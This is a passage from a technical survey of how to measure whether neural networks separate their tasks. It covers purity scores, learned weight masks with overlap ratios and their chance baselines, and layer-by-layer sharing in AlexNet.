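| B | start | – | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/9 |
| h1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| h4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| h5 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| y1 | 5/6, 1/6 | 4/9 | start | – |
| y2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | start | – |
| Average | | 31/63 = 0.49 | | 601/1008 = 0.60 |

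The hidden neurons alone average 0.6 from the input side and 0.8 from the output side, the same as in the counts, because each has a purity of 0 or 1. Including the outputs and inputs lowers the averages. From the input side, the zero for y2 means that task 2's answer depends as much on task 1's input as on its own, which a count of hidden neurons does not reveal.

When dependence is traced back from the outputs, including the inputs can distort the score. In the what-and-where network, all 25 cells of the picture feed all 18 hidden neurons, so each cell's shares just reflect how many hidden neurons each task has. The table applies the architecture version to four ways of dividing the hidden layer.

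| Hidden neurons for "what" / "where" | Hidden neurons only | Hidden and input neurons |
|---|---|---|
| all 18 shared | 0 | 0 |
| 9 / 9 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 14 / 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 17 / 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

No split network can reach 1 in the last column, and the uneven 17/1 split gets the highest score. If the tasks share their inputs, the average over the hidden neurons is therefore safer to compare.

### Why purity falls with distance

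Every neuron's shares are a weighted average of other neurons' shares. The purity formula is convex, which means that the purity of an average of two different sets of shares is always lower than the average of their purities. On the input side, a neuron's purity therefore cannot exceed the weighted average of the purities of the neurons that feed it, so it can never be purer than the purest of them.

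In a network where each layer feeds only the next, the highest input-side purity in a layer thus never rises with depth. Average purity can rise, for instance if one neuron in ten is pure and the next layer takes most of its input from that one. But once every neuron in a layer is mixed, no later neuron can be pure. The same argument applies in reverse to output-side purity, which tends to rise towards the outputs. Connections that skip layers weaken the pattern, since a late neuron connected directly to an input can be pure even when an earlier layer is entirely mixed.

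The effect is large even before training. An untrained network might have 32 inputs, 16 for each of two tasks, followed by fully connected layers of 32 neurons, with weights drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. Its expected input-side purity is about 0.01 in the first hidden layer and 0.0004 in the second. Purity levels off at about 0.0003 in later layers because all the neurons in a layer average the same earlier neurons and so have nearly the same shares.

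Output-side purity rises with depth even in an untrained network, so the same trend in a trained network doesn't by itself show that the later layers learned to separate the tasks. The trend is informative only if it differs from a baseline, which can be either the same network before training or a copy with the trained weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copy is the better control for the weight version of the measure, because training often leaves a few large weights among many small ones, and a neuron dominated by two or three large weights is likely to look fairly pure whichever task they come from.

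Other ways of tracing from the outputs need a baseline too. When Shi and colleagues silenced individual weights in their five-task network, they found more single-task weights in the deeper layers, but averaging alone would also make a purity score rise with depth.

Mathematicians have studied repeated averaging of this kind in general. If we divide the absolute weights entering each neuron by their sum, a layer's weights form a row-stochastic matrix, whose rows contain non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Tracing shares through a layered network multiplies these matrices. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies attention matrices in the same way in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) applies the classical theory of such products to attention rollout.

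The theory's Dobrushin coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 for each matrix, can also be applied to purity. The gap between the largest and smallest task-1 share in a layer is at most the previous layer's gap times this coefficient, so multiplying the coefficients of successive layers gives an upper bound on the gap in a deep layer. The actual gap can be much smaller, because the coefficient of a product of matrices can be less than the product of their coefficients.

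### "Where" first, then "what"

Hüsken and colleagues tracked the output-side weight score of a fully connected network with 18 hidden neurons as it learned the what-and-where task. The architecture score would be 0 throughout, because every hidden neuron feeds every output. The median weight score over ten runs rose steeply while the network was learning "where", fell as it started to learn "what", and then rose again.

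The first rise does not mean that the hidden neurons had divided the work. Hüsken and colleagues also plotted the average difference between the "where" and "what" shares, and in this phase the neurons leaned towards "where" as a group. For two tasks, the two curves have an exact relationship. If x is a neuron's "where" share minus its "what" share, its purity is x², and over any set of neurons

$$\text{average of } x^2 = (\text{average of } x)^2 + \text{variance of } x$$

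If every neuron has x = 0.8, the average purity is 0.64 and the variance of x is 0, so one task dominates the whole network and the tasks are not separated. If half the neurons have x = 0.8 and the other half have x = −0.8, the average purity is still 0.64, but the variance is also 0.64, and the tasks are separated because each has its own neurons.

This suggests that the fall and the second rise may occur because a network that leans towards "where" has to reassign neurons to "what", and many of them pass through a mixed state on the way. Hüsken and colleagues describe this as a restructuring. Reporting the variance of x alongside the average purity would distinguish the two kinds of rise at any stage of training.

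### Fast learners and accurate learners

In their main experiments, Hüsken and colleagues tested whether evolution separates a network when the problem is completely separable. The network had six binary inputs and two outputs. Each output had to sort the eight possible patterns of its own three inputs into two classes, with four patterns randomly assigned to each. The network trained on all 64 input combinations.

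Every network had 10 hidden neurons and 40 connections, with no fixed layers. In each generation, 10 parents produced 70 offspring, and the 10 best offspring became the next parents. The only mutation moved a connection to a random new place. The procedure did not directly favour separation.

Hüsken and colleagues evolved networks for two separate goals, accuracy and fast learning. For accuracy, they trained each network for 200 cycles and selected mainly for low remaining error. In one variant the offspring inherited their parents' trained weights, and in another they started from random weights. For fast learning, they stopped training once a network classified all 64 patterns correctly and selected for the fewest cycles. One variant used the same problem throughout, and the other used a new separable problem in every generation.

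All four variants eliminated classification errors by the sixth generation and kept improving on their own goal for about a hundred more generations. Input-side purity generally rose with performance, but the two goals led to different versions of it. Across 200 runs, fast learners had a higher median architecture purity, while accurate models had a higher median weight purity, close to 1. Both differences were statistically significant.

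Hüsken and colleagues' explanation is that long training can make up for imperfect wiring. If a connection carries the wrong task's input, 200 training cycles are enough to shrink its weight almost to nothing, so there is little selection pressure to remove it. A fast learner stops training before its weights can be adjusted this finely, so it depends on having suitable wiring from the start. Architecture purity was highest when the problem changed in every generation. A crossing connection may do no harm on one problem, but it will interfere with some of the problems in a long series.

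These results depend on how the outputs were trained. The networks had linear outputs, which can take any value. When Hüsken and colleagues used outputs limited to the range from 0 to 1, they got similar results with squared error and targets of 0.1 and 0.9. With targets of 0 and 1, they could not reproduce the results with either squared error or cross-entropy.

In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria mentions only the failure under cross-entropy, which tends to favour sharing anyway. That tendency can't explain the failure under squared error. Hüsken and colleagues instead suspect the targets, which are 0 and 1. An output limited to the range between them can only approach them, so training keeps increasing the weights, which became orders of magnitude larger than in the other simulations.

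Networks with higher purity also don't necessarily perform better. Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria evolved networks to make two different classifications from the same two numbers, a task that networks can learn with or without separation. They compared an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with one that first tried deleting shared neurons and shared connections, running each with and without a penalty for low output-side architecture purity. Purity stayed low without the penalty, but with it the modified algorithm produced almost completely separated networks at every connection density they tried. The networks learned to classify about equally well under all four combinations of algorithm and penalty.

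### Why the network's size has to be fixed

The numbers of hidden neurons and connections were set at 10 and 40 as a precaution, because Hüsken and colleagues had found that the score depends strongly on both and that even slight selection for small networks produced scores close to 1.

Chance explains much of this. Suppose a neuron reads n inputs, picked at random from a large pool in which each of two tasks has half, and all weights are equal. The difference between its shares is then the average of n random values of +1 or −1, and the expected purity is

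$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \frac{1}{n}$$

A neuron with one incoming connection is always pure. With two connections its expected purity is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.1. Removing connections at random therefore raises purity without making the network more organised, and selection for small networks removes many connections. In the evolved networks, the 40 connections were spread over 12 hidden and output neurons, an average of 3.3 each.

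Fixing the totals keeps this average constant, but a mutation that only moves connections can still raise the chance level of purity by spreading them unevenly. For example, two neurons with three connections each have an expected purity of one third. If the first neuron instead has one connection and the second has five, their average expected purity rises to 0.6. A shuffled baseline that preserves each neuron's number of incoming connections would detect this.

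The same caution applies when comparing networks of different densities. Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria found higher purity in sparser networks with both of their algorithms when they did not select for purity. Part of that increase would also occur in randomly wired networks.

### Choosing an end to start from

Tracing has to start at an end of the network where the grouping is known. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019) studied two problems in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, one of which calls for tracing forward from the inputs and the other for tracing back from the outputs. They did not calculate purity. They used a Q score to find each evolved network's groups and compared these with a grouping recommended in advance, which also requires deciding where to look.

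One is the retina problem, a different task from what-and-where despite the similar name. A network has eight inputs, four for the left half of a tiny picture and four for the right. Eight of the 16 possible patterns in each half are targets, and the single output should be positive only if both halves show a target. The inputs divide into left and right, but the output can't be used to separate the neurons, because every neuron that has any effect feeds into it.

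Even on the input side, a perfect solution can't score 1 if the average includes the output, which has to combine the two halves. The retina problem is therefore separable only up to its last step. For such networks, Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria propose using the output side by leaving out the final output and treating the hidden neurons that feed it, and nothing else, as the outputs. In a well-organised retina network, these might be one neuron that detects a target on the left and another that detects one on the right. The grouping then comes from the wiring instead of the task, so it's less certain that the groups mean anything.

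The other problem is to make a simulated six-legged robot walk as far as possible. Each leg has three movements, two at the hip (up and down, back and forth) and one at the knee, so the network has 18 outputs. Its six inputs report the robot's speed and heading, but the network contains loops and can generate a walking rhythm without any input. Many good controllers had all their inputs disconnected, so dependence could not be traced forward from the inputs. Ellefsen and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs by kind of movement, six to a group.

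The outputs could instead form six groups of three, one per leg. When evolution rewarded agreement with the recommended grouping, 92 percent of the best retina networks matched it perfectly, but only 42 percent of the best robot controllers did. When evolution rewarded a high Q score with no particular grouping, 22 percent of the retina networks developed the left-right division, and no robot controller developed the recommended grouping. Yet the controllers rewarded for a high Q score walked about as well as those rewarded for agreement with the recommended grouping.

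Purity would have the same weakness here. It can be computed for any supplied grouping, so a low value can mean either that the network mixes its tasks or that it divides the work according to a different grouping.

When a network's inputs and outputs both divide naturally by task, it's worth scoring both. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, did this for a network that stores two independent bits, each with its own input channels and its own output. They divided the hidden neurons into two groups in advance and compared the absolute weights linking each group directly to each bit's inputs and outputs, without tracing through intermediate neurons. For a second task, separating two signals that had been added together, they defined only the output score, because no input belonged to either signal alone.

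### Scale, sign and activity

Purity uses the size of a weight to measure its influence, and this can fail even in a simple network. Many modern networks use ReLU neurons, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds to its input) by 9, its output becomes nine times as large. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 9, every later neuron receives the same input as before.

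This rescaling doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the score. Suppose an output receives input from two ReLU neurons, one that depends only on A and one that depends only on B, each with a weight of 1. The output's shares are one half each, so its purity is 0. After we rescale the first neuron as described, its outgoing weight is 1/9. The shares become 0.1 and 0.9, and the purity rises to 0.64. The weight version therefore needs a convention for the scale of each neuron, such as multiplying every weight by the typical activity of the neuron it comes from. The architecture version avoids this problem but ignores real differences in strength.

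A weight-based measure counts a large weight in full even if the neuron it comes from is never active, or is always equally active and so carries no information about the input. Detecting such neurons requires running the network, as in the activity-based measures for recurrent networks.

Dropping the signs is a more serious simplification, because it rules out cancellation. Consider two inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden neurons that simply add up their weighted inputs:

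$$h_a = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_b = x_1 - x_2$$

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}h_a + \tfrac{1}{2}h_b = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}h_a - \tfrac{1}{2}h_b = x_2$$

Each output depends only on its own input, but all four neurons have shares of one half, so the network scores 0 from both the input side and the output side. Subtraction undoes the mixing perfectly, but averaging can't undo it, so no later layer could raise the input-side score.

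Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on a completely separable problem, in which each of four outputs is a function of one input. Ordinary training produced mixed wiring, with the dependence on the wrong inputs cancelling out before the output. Adding a standard penalty on the squared weights did not change this, because mixing the tasks does not increase that penalty.

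This also limits how far the result for accurate models generalizes. Long training brought weight purity close to 1 in the networks that Hüsken and colleagues evolved, but those networks had only 40 connections. The larger, fully connected network gave accurate answers without separate wiring for each task.

Separate wiring emerged when Qian and colleagues trained networks with random noise that was stronger in more active neurons. Noise of constant strength did not produce it. They also produced separate wiring without noise, using a penalty that multiplies each squared outgoing weight by the squared activity of the neuron it comes from.

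A low purity score is still meaningful in such cases, because a small error can upset the cancellation. If h_a in the small example comes out 10 percent too high, y₁ becomes x₁ + 0.05(x₁ + x₂), so task 2's input affects task 1's answer. Qian and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. When they added noise during testing, the networks trained with their penalty made smaller errors than those trained with the standard one, if there had been enough training data for separate wiring to form.

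## Counting shared weights with learned masks

Purity estimates a connection's importance from the size of its weight. This estimate is misleading when weights cancel each other out or when neurons have different scales. Csordás and colleagues instead look for the weights that a trained network needs for a given task, and record them in a mask for that task.

Their example of a neuron that only relays signals for several computations comes from the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries a state from each step to the next. Some of its neurons are gates, whose activity controls how much of the state the network keeps, overwrites or passes on. Each gate has one set of incoming weights from the current input and another from the previous state.

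In an LSTM with 42 inputs and 256 state neurons, a gate has 298 such weights. If one task controls the gate only through the input and another only through the state, counting neurons gives one shared neuron, while counting connections gives 298 exclusive connections and none shared. Training on one task then doesn't change the other's weights into the gate. But both tasks still use the same gate, so they can't set it to different values at the same time.

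### Learning a mask

The experimenter trains the network on all its tasks and then freezes the weights. To find the mask for one task, a program gives each weight w_i a trainable number l_i, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

$$P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}, \qquad w_i' = b_i\, w_i$$

Here b_i is 1 if the program keeps the weight and 0 if it removes it. Every probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the program draws random masks from the current probabilities, runs the masked network on examples of the chosen task and adjusts the l_i to reduce

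$$\text{error on the task} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every l_i down at the same rate, so a weight's probability stays high only if removing the weight would raise the error enough to offset this push. At the end, the program keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little.

The masks are binary because intermediate values would rescale the weights, which could change the function the network computes. But a small change in l_i usually leaves b_i the same, so a binary mask gives no direction for adjusting l_i during training. The program therefore uses the binary mask to calculate the network's output and a smooth approximation of the mask to calculate the adjustments.

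The result depends on the penalty strength α. If α is too small, the masks keep unnecessary weights and the tasks seem to share more than they do, while too large an α removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on all the tasks together, raise α until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it slightly until the masked network performs adequately, for example at more than 95 percent of its original accuracy.

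### Two measures of overlap

Let A and B be the sets of weights that the masks for two tasks keep. Csordás and colleagues compare them with two ratios, intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

In the notation of the basic count, IoU is N₁₂/(N₁ + N₂ + N₁₂), so the degree of separation for connections is 1 − IoU. IoMin is the fraction of the smaller mask's weights that are also in the larger one.

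The two ratios differ most when one task's weights are a subset of the other's. Suppose task 1 needs 100 weights and task 2 needs those 100 and 280 more. IoMin is 1, but IoU is only 100/380, or 0.26. The degree of separation is then 0.74, although task 1 shares all its weights with task 2.

### Keeping different functions apart

Csordás and colleagues ask whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when it needs one function twice. Separating different functions is desirable, but learning separate copies of the same function is wasteful because it takes more data and more weights.

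To study different functions, they trained networks to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same 40 inputs for the digits and the same 20 outputs, and two more inputs specify the operation. One network was an LSTM, and the other was a feedforward network, in which each layer feeds only the next, with 2,000 neurons in each hidden layer.

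In both networks, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the input and output layers may help to switch between the operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU for the whole network could be at most 0.26, even if multiplication used every addition weight.

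They also inverted the masks, removing the weights that one operation needs, and tested the remaining network. The table gives the accuracy in percent. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | those for multiplication | 20 | 17 |
| LSTM | those for addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | those for multiplication | 1 | 2 |

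Neither network shows a double dissociation. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights harms addition much more than multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both tasks. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights ruins both.

The two networks also make different errors. On multiplication problems, with only its addition weights, the feedforward network gave the sum 99 percent of the time. The LSTM gave the sum 21 percent of the time and neither the sum nor the product 75 percent of the time. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the two operations are more intertwined in the LSTM. They see some tendency towards specialization in both networks, but perhaps not enough to prevent interference.

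They found clearer separation between classes of images. For each of ten classes, they trained a mask on the other nine and compared it with a mask trained on all ten, leaving the connections to the output neurons in place. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small image network, and by almost 100 percent in some cases in a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes changed little. But these drops may overstate the number of exclusive weights, because training a mask without airplanes can reduce error by removing any weights that lead the network to classify images as airplanes.

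### Reusing the same function

For the second question, the task was to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. Since both pairs require the same function, the hidden layers could use the same weights for both, as long as the first layer converted the pairs to a common form.

A feedforward network can't use the same neurons for two different sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time. They tested the LSTM with the two pairs together and with one after the other. In every case, the pairs shared few weights. They shared none in the first and last layers, as expected when each pair has its own inputs and outputs.

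Removing one pair's weights from the whole network also cuts that pair's inputs and outputs, so accuracy on its sum would fall even if the hidden layers were fully shared. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, removing weights only from the hidden layers and keeping the weights in the first and last layers that the full task needs. The table gives the percent accuracy on the first and second sums.

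| Network | Weights removed | Whole network: first / second sum | Hidden layers only: first / second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | first sum's | 20 / 94 | 7 / 62 |
| Feedforward | second sum's | 92 / 21 | 63 / 8 |
| LSTM, pairs together | first sum's | 2 / 100 | 16 / 97 |
| LSTM, pairs together | second sum's | 99 / 2 | 99 / 16 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | first sum's | 4 / 96 | 25 / 94 |
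| LSTM, one pair at a time | second sum's | 99 / 3 | 76 / 42 |

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. Addition and multiplication shared more weights than the two additions did. Csordás and colleagues infer that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same computation. They suggest this is because reusing weights requires the network to route data from different places into the same weights in a common form, which ordinary training rarely achieves.

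A sequence of image tasks, each to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffling of the pixels, gave a similar result. Csordás and colleagues reset the first layer before every task so that it could learn to undo the new shuffle, which made all the later layers reusable. Nearly complete sharing would have been ideal, but tasks shared less than 20 percent of their weights with earlier ones while the network still had free weights. Sharing rose when a layer ran out of free weights, and also when new masks started with a 0.88 probability of including each old weight and 0.27 for each new one, so more reuse was possible than training produced by default.

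### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two masks keep fractions p and q of the weights in a large layer, chosen independently. Both masks keep a given weight with probability pq, and at least one keeps it with probability p + q − pq. The expected ratios are therefore approximately

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}, \qquad \text{IoMin} \approx \max(p, q)$$

| Mask 1 keeps | Mask 2 keeps | IoU by chance | IoMin by chance | Highest possible IoU |
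|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10% | 38% | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 |

An IoU of 0.30 is about twice the chance level if each mask keeps a quarter of the weights, but slightly below it if each keeps half. Raw overlap should therefore be reported with its chance level, as neuron counts should. One way to adjust for chance is to subtract the expected IoU and divide by 1 minus the expected IoU, so that chance overlap scores 0 and identical masks score 1. The two cases then score 0.18 and −0.05.

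Biologists know IoU as the Jaccard or Tanimoto coefficient and use it to measure how often two species occur in the same places. According to *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019), even biologists have seldom tested whether an IoU value differs from chance.

The baseline has to be calculated layer by layer. For example, suppose two layers are the same size and two masks each keep 90 percent of the first layer and 10 percent of the second. If the masks are independent within each layer, their expected IoU is 0.82/1.18, or 0.69, because both keep most of their weights in the same layer. A baseline calculated only from the overall share of weights kept, which is half for each mask, would be 0.33.

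This also affects the layer-by-layer results for addition and multiplication. The feedforward network has 84,000 weights in its first layer, 4 million between successive hidden layers and 40,000 in its output layer. If each mask kept 10,000 weights in every layer, the chance IoU would be 0.06 in the first layer, 0.001 in the hidden layers and 0.14 in the output layer. Some of the extra overlap in the first and output layers may therefore be due to their smaller size. Csordás and colleagues mostly rely on the accuracy lost when they remove weights, rather than on the amount of overlap.

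The penalty changes the chance level too. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained one language model on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating and reversing, and learned a mask for each. Their masks select neurons' activities instead of weights. The weakest penalty they tried kept 30 percent of the activities for copying and 65 percent for repeating, while a penalty 100 times stronger kept 13 and 20 percent. All four masks reproduced the model's behaviour well, scoring at least 0.94 out of 1, but the chance IoU between copying and repeating fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

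Most pairs of operations had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. That is well above the 0.11 that the formula gives by chance for two masks that each keep about 20 percent. Chance would give 0.24 for two masks that each keep 39 percent, as the largest mask did. The masks for reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, and shifting overlapped more, with IoUs from 0.36 to 0.42. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the small copying mask lay largely inside the others. But the masks for operations on a single string kept few activities in some parts of the model and many in others, which raises their overlap for the same reason as in the two-layer example.

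Independence is a low standard, because even masks for unrelated tasks should overlap more than the formula predicts. Every task is likely to need some of the largest weights, and a weight is useful only as part of a complete path to an output. The overlap between two masks trained separately for the same task gives an upper reference point. Csordás and colleagues measured this overlap for pairs of image classes and found an average IoU of 0.93.

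### Whether the network uses what the mask finds

A mask shows that certain weights are sufficient for a task, but this doesn't prove that the complete network uses them. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues showed that masks can make even a network with random weights perform a task to some extent, so learning a mask can create an ability that the original network lacked.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the mask had created a new computation by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If it had, the masked half should not work with the unmasked half. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double addition task with its early layers masked. A smaller version did not have this problem. They suspect that the large network combined several parallel solutions and that the mask cut some of them in half.

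They also checked that the method can detect sharing. In the double-addition network, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely there.

These checks make it less likely that the masks created new computations, but they don't show that the network depends on the weights a mask keeps. Removing those weights is a more direct test, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used in *Break It Down*. Their networks had to find the odd one out among four images or sentences. In one version, three images showed one shape inside and touching another, and the fourth broke this rule. They learned a mask for each half of the rule, "inside" and "touching". They then tested whether the masked network could apply only that half, and whether the network without the weights the mask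 kept could apply only the other.

Networks with random weights passed the first test, because their masks produced subnetworks that applied the intended half of the rule better than the other half. They failed the second test, which removes the chosen weights. In random image networks, removing them reduced accuracy on both halves to chance. Lepori and colleagues compared trained and random networks on this test for 10 combinations of network, rule and half, and found significant differences in 7, including all four language combinations.

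This comparison somewhat favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask-training settings that gave those networks the largest difference between the halves after removal, and used the same settings for the random networks.

They also compared masks within one image network that had learned a rule with two halves, "inside" and the number of shapes. In the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, the IoU between the masks for the two halves was 0.03 to 0.12. The masks kept about 27 and 15 percent of the weights, and independent masks of those sizes would have an IoU of 0.11 by chance. The comparison used only the weights common to all three masks for each half, so the actual chance level was lower. The low overlap is therefore consistent with independent masks and is not evidence that the network separates the two halves more than chance would.

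Removing weights can also mislead if the network has more than one way to do a task. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers of the double-addition network and left the input and output layers completely unmasked, accuracy on both sums stayed around 90 percent. The network apparently contained more than one subnetwork that could compute that sum, and the mask covered only one of them, so the weights in a mask can be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it.

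What replaces a removed part also matters. Mondorf and colleagues obtained noticeably different masks when they replaced activities with zero than when they replaced them with their average. However, their method recovered every neuron involved in small networks whose working parts they knew in advance. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* provides further support, since its mask-based score agrees qualitatively with two other measures of function in networks built from two groups of neurons. Shi and colleagues avoid learned masks by selecting weights at a fixed quantile of ablation scores.

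### When almost every weight is shared

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) applied learned masks to two networks that steer a simulated agent to a chosen target. One collects objects of a given colour in a simple grid world, and the other guides an underwater vehicle to a given species. Each network has one extra input per target, set to 1 for the chosen target and 0 for the rest.

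Mask training removed about 13 percent of the weights in the grid-world network and 33 percent in the underwater one. Of the weights that at least one target still used, 96.8 and 98.2 percent, respectively, were used by every target, and only 1.6 and 1.5 percent by a single one. The masks overlap more than they would by chance, since two independent masks that each keep 87 percent of the weights would have an IoU of 0.77, and two that each keep 67 percent would have an IoU of 0.50.

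Between 81 and 85 percent of the exclusive weights start at the extra inputs, and they are exclusive because of how those inputs encode the target. When the vehicle is looking for a crab, the inputs for the other species are 0, so their weights have no effect and the penalty removes them. Without these weights, only about 0.3 and 0.2 percent of the weights are exclusive to one target.

Liu and colleagues argue that the shared weights carry largely non-redundant knowledge, because mask training would otherwise have removed them. That inference depends on a strong penalty, since a weak one leaves unnecessary weights in every mask. The underwater network's masks may also be nearly identical because the network had not learned to treat the species very differently. It performed about equally on all targets, below the best achievable level, and masking it for one target did not markedly reduce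 its performance on the others. Increasing the penalty until performance starts to fall would show how many of the shared weights each target needs.

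## Image networks with two tasks: sharing from layer to layer

The what-and-where network has only one hidden layer, so it can't show at which layer two tasks separate. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, studied this in deeper networks that recognise photographs. They wanted to explain why the brain has separate visual pathways, and hypothesised that related tasks share most of their units, while unrelated tasks share fewer and fewer in layers closer to the outputs.

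### Two networks, one set of images

Scholte and colleagues trained two versions of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply small grids of weights called filters at every position in the picture, followed by two fully connected hidden layers. The researchers split the output layer into two groups, one per task.

Both networks learned from the same set of about half a million photographs, each overlaid with a three-letter label of random size, colour and position. Both had to assign the object in the photograph to one of 234 narrow classes. For its second task, one network had to assign the object to one of 15 broad classes, which together contain the 234 narrow ones. The other had to identify the label, which also came from 15 classes.

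The table gives the percentage of 11,800 validation images for which the right answer was not among the network's five best guesses.

| | Narrow class | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 97.9 | 66.7 |
| Related tasks (broad class) | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Unrelated tasks (label) | 15.2 | 4.9 |

Both networks learned both of their tasks well, so a difference in sharing can't come from one of them having failed at a task.

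### Scoring a unit's contribution

The contribution score measures how much the network's confidence in a class depends on one unit. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the class for a particular image. The experimenter replaces the unit's activity with 100 noisy values, one after another, and averages the resulting probabilities to get p̃. In the appendix to *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, the contribution is a difference in log-odds:

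$$c = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \; - \; \log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

Scholte and colleagues average this over more than 500 images and then over each task's classes, so each unit has one score per task.

Log-odds reflect changes that don't show up in accuracy. When a probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the odds fall from 9 to 4, which contributes 0.81 in natural logarithms. A fall from 0.999 to 0.998 halves the odds and contributes 0.69, although it would hardly ever change the network's answer.

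### From scores to sharing per layer

Scholte and colleagues present the scores as coloured charts and do not calculate a degree of sharing for each layer. Each cell in a chart is a unit, coloured blue if it contributes mainly to the narrow classes and yellow if mainly to the second task. A unit that contributes equally to both is grey or white, and one that contributes little to either is nearly black. They consider a layer highly shared if its cells range from black through grey to white.

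This reading treats idle units as shared, but the basic count leaves them out. A layer of mostly black cells therefore looks shared on the chart, even if all of its few active units are exclusive.

A graded version of the IoU, the overlap ratio for masks, would avoid this. If c₁ and c₂ are a unit's scores for the two tasks, with any negative score set to 0, then

$$\text{sharing in a layer} = \frac{\sum_i \min(c_{1i},\, c_{2i})}{\sum_i \max(c_{1i},\, c_{2i})}$$

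Idle units add almost nothing to either sum. But each task's scores must first be rescaled to add up to 1 within the layer. Suppose four units score 4, 4, 2 and 2 for one task and 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. Both tasks depend on the four units in the same proportions, but the ratio is 3/12, or 0.25, before rescaling and 1 after.

The charts show such an imbalance. In both networks, many units contribute strongly to the narrow classes and weakly to the second task. Scholte and colleagues suggest that telling more than 200 classes apart takes more units. A mostly blue layer may therefore mean that one task dominates it, not that the tasks have separate units.

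### Related and unrelated tasks

Sharing was high in every layer of the network with related tasks. In the network with unrelated tasks, sharing decreased towards the higher layers, although every layer still had some units that contributed to both tasks. The difference was clear in layers 2 to 5, where units in the related-task network contributed much more equally to the two tasks.

The first layer should have been the most shared, but in the unrelated-task network it was less shared than predicted. Scholte and colleagues suggest that reading the labels requires this layer to detect little more than horizontal and vertical lines.

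The two networks have the same layers and use the same images, so each is a baseline for the other. Averaging alone can make output-side scores rise with depth, but it would do so in both networks, so it doesn't explain why sharing fell in only one of them.

The comparison has only one network per condition, so it doesn't show how much the charts would vary between training runs. The related pair is also an extreme case, because the narrow class determines the broad one. Any evidence that a picture shows a particular breed of dog is also evidence that it shows a dog.

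Scholte and colleagues use the unrelated-task network to illustrate how conclusions about the brain could depend on where researchers record. An observer who recorded only from the network's middle layers would find information about both tasks mixed together and conclude that the network uses a distributed code, while an observer who recorded at the top would find one area for text and another for objects.

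### Faces and objects

Scholte and colleagues had to assume which tasks were related. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) began by testing whether their tasks were related. They trained separate networks, one type on faces and the other on objects, and each did poorly on the other's task. The features a network learns for one of these tasks are therefore a poor basis for the other.

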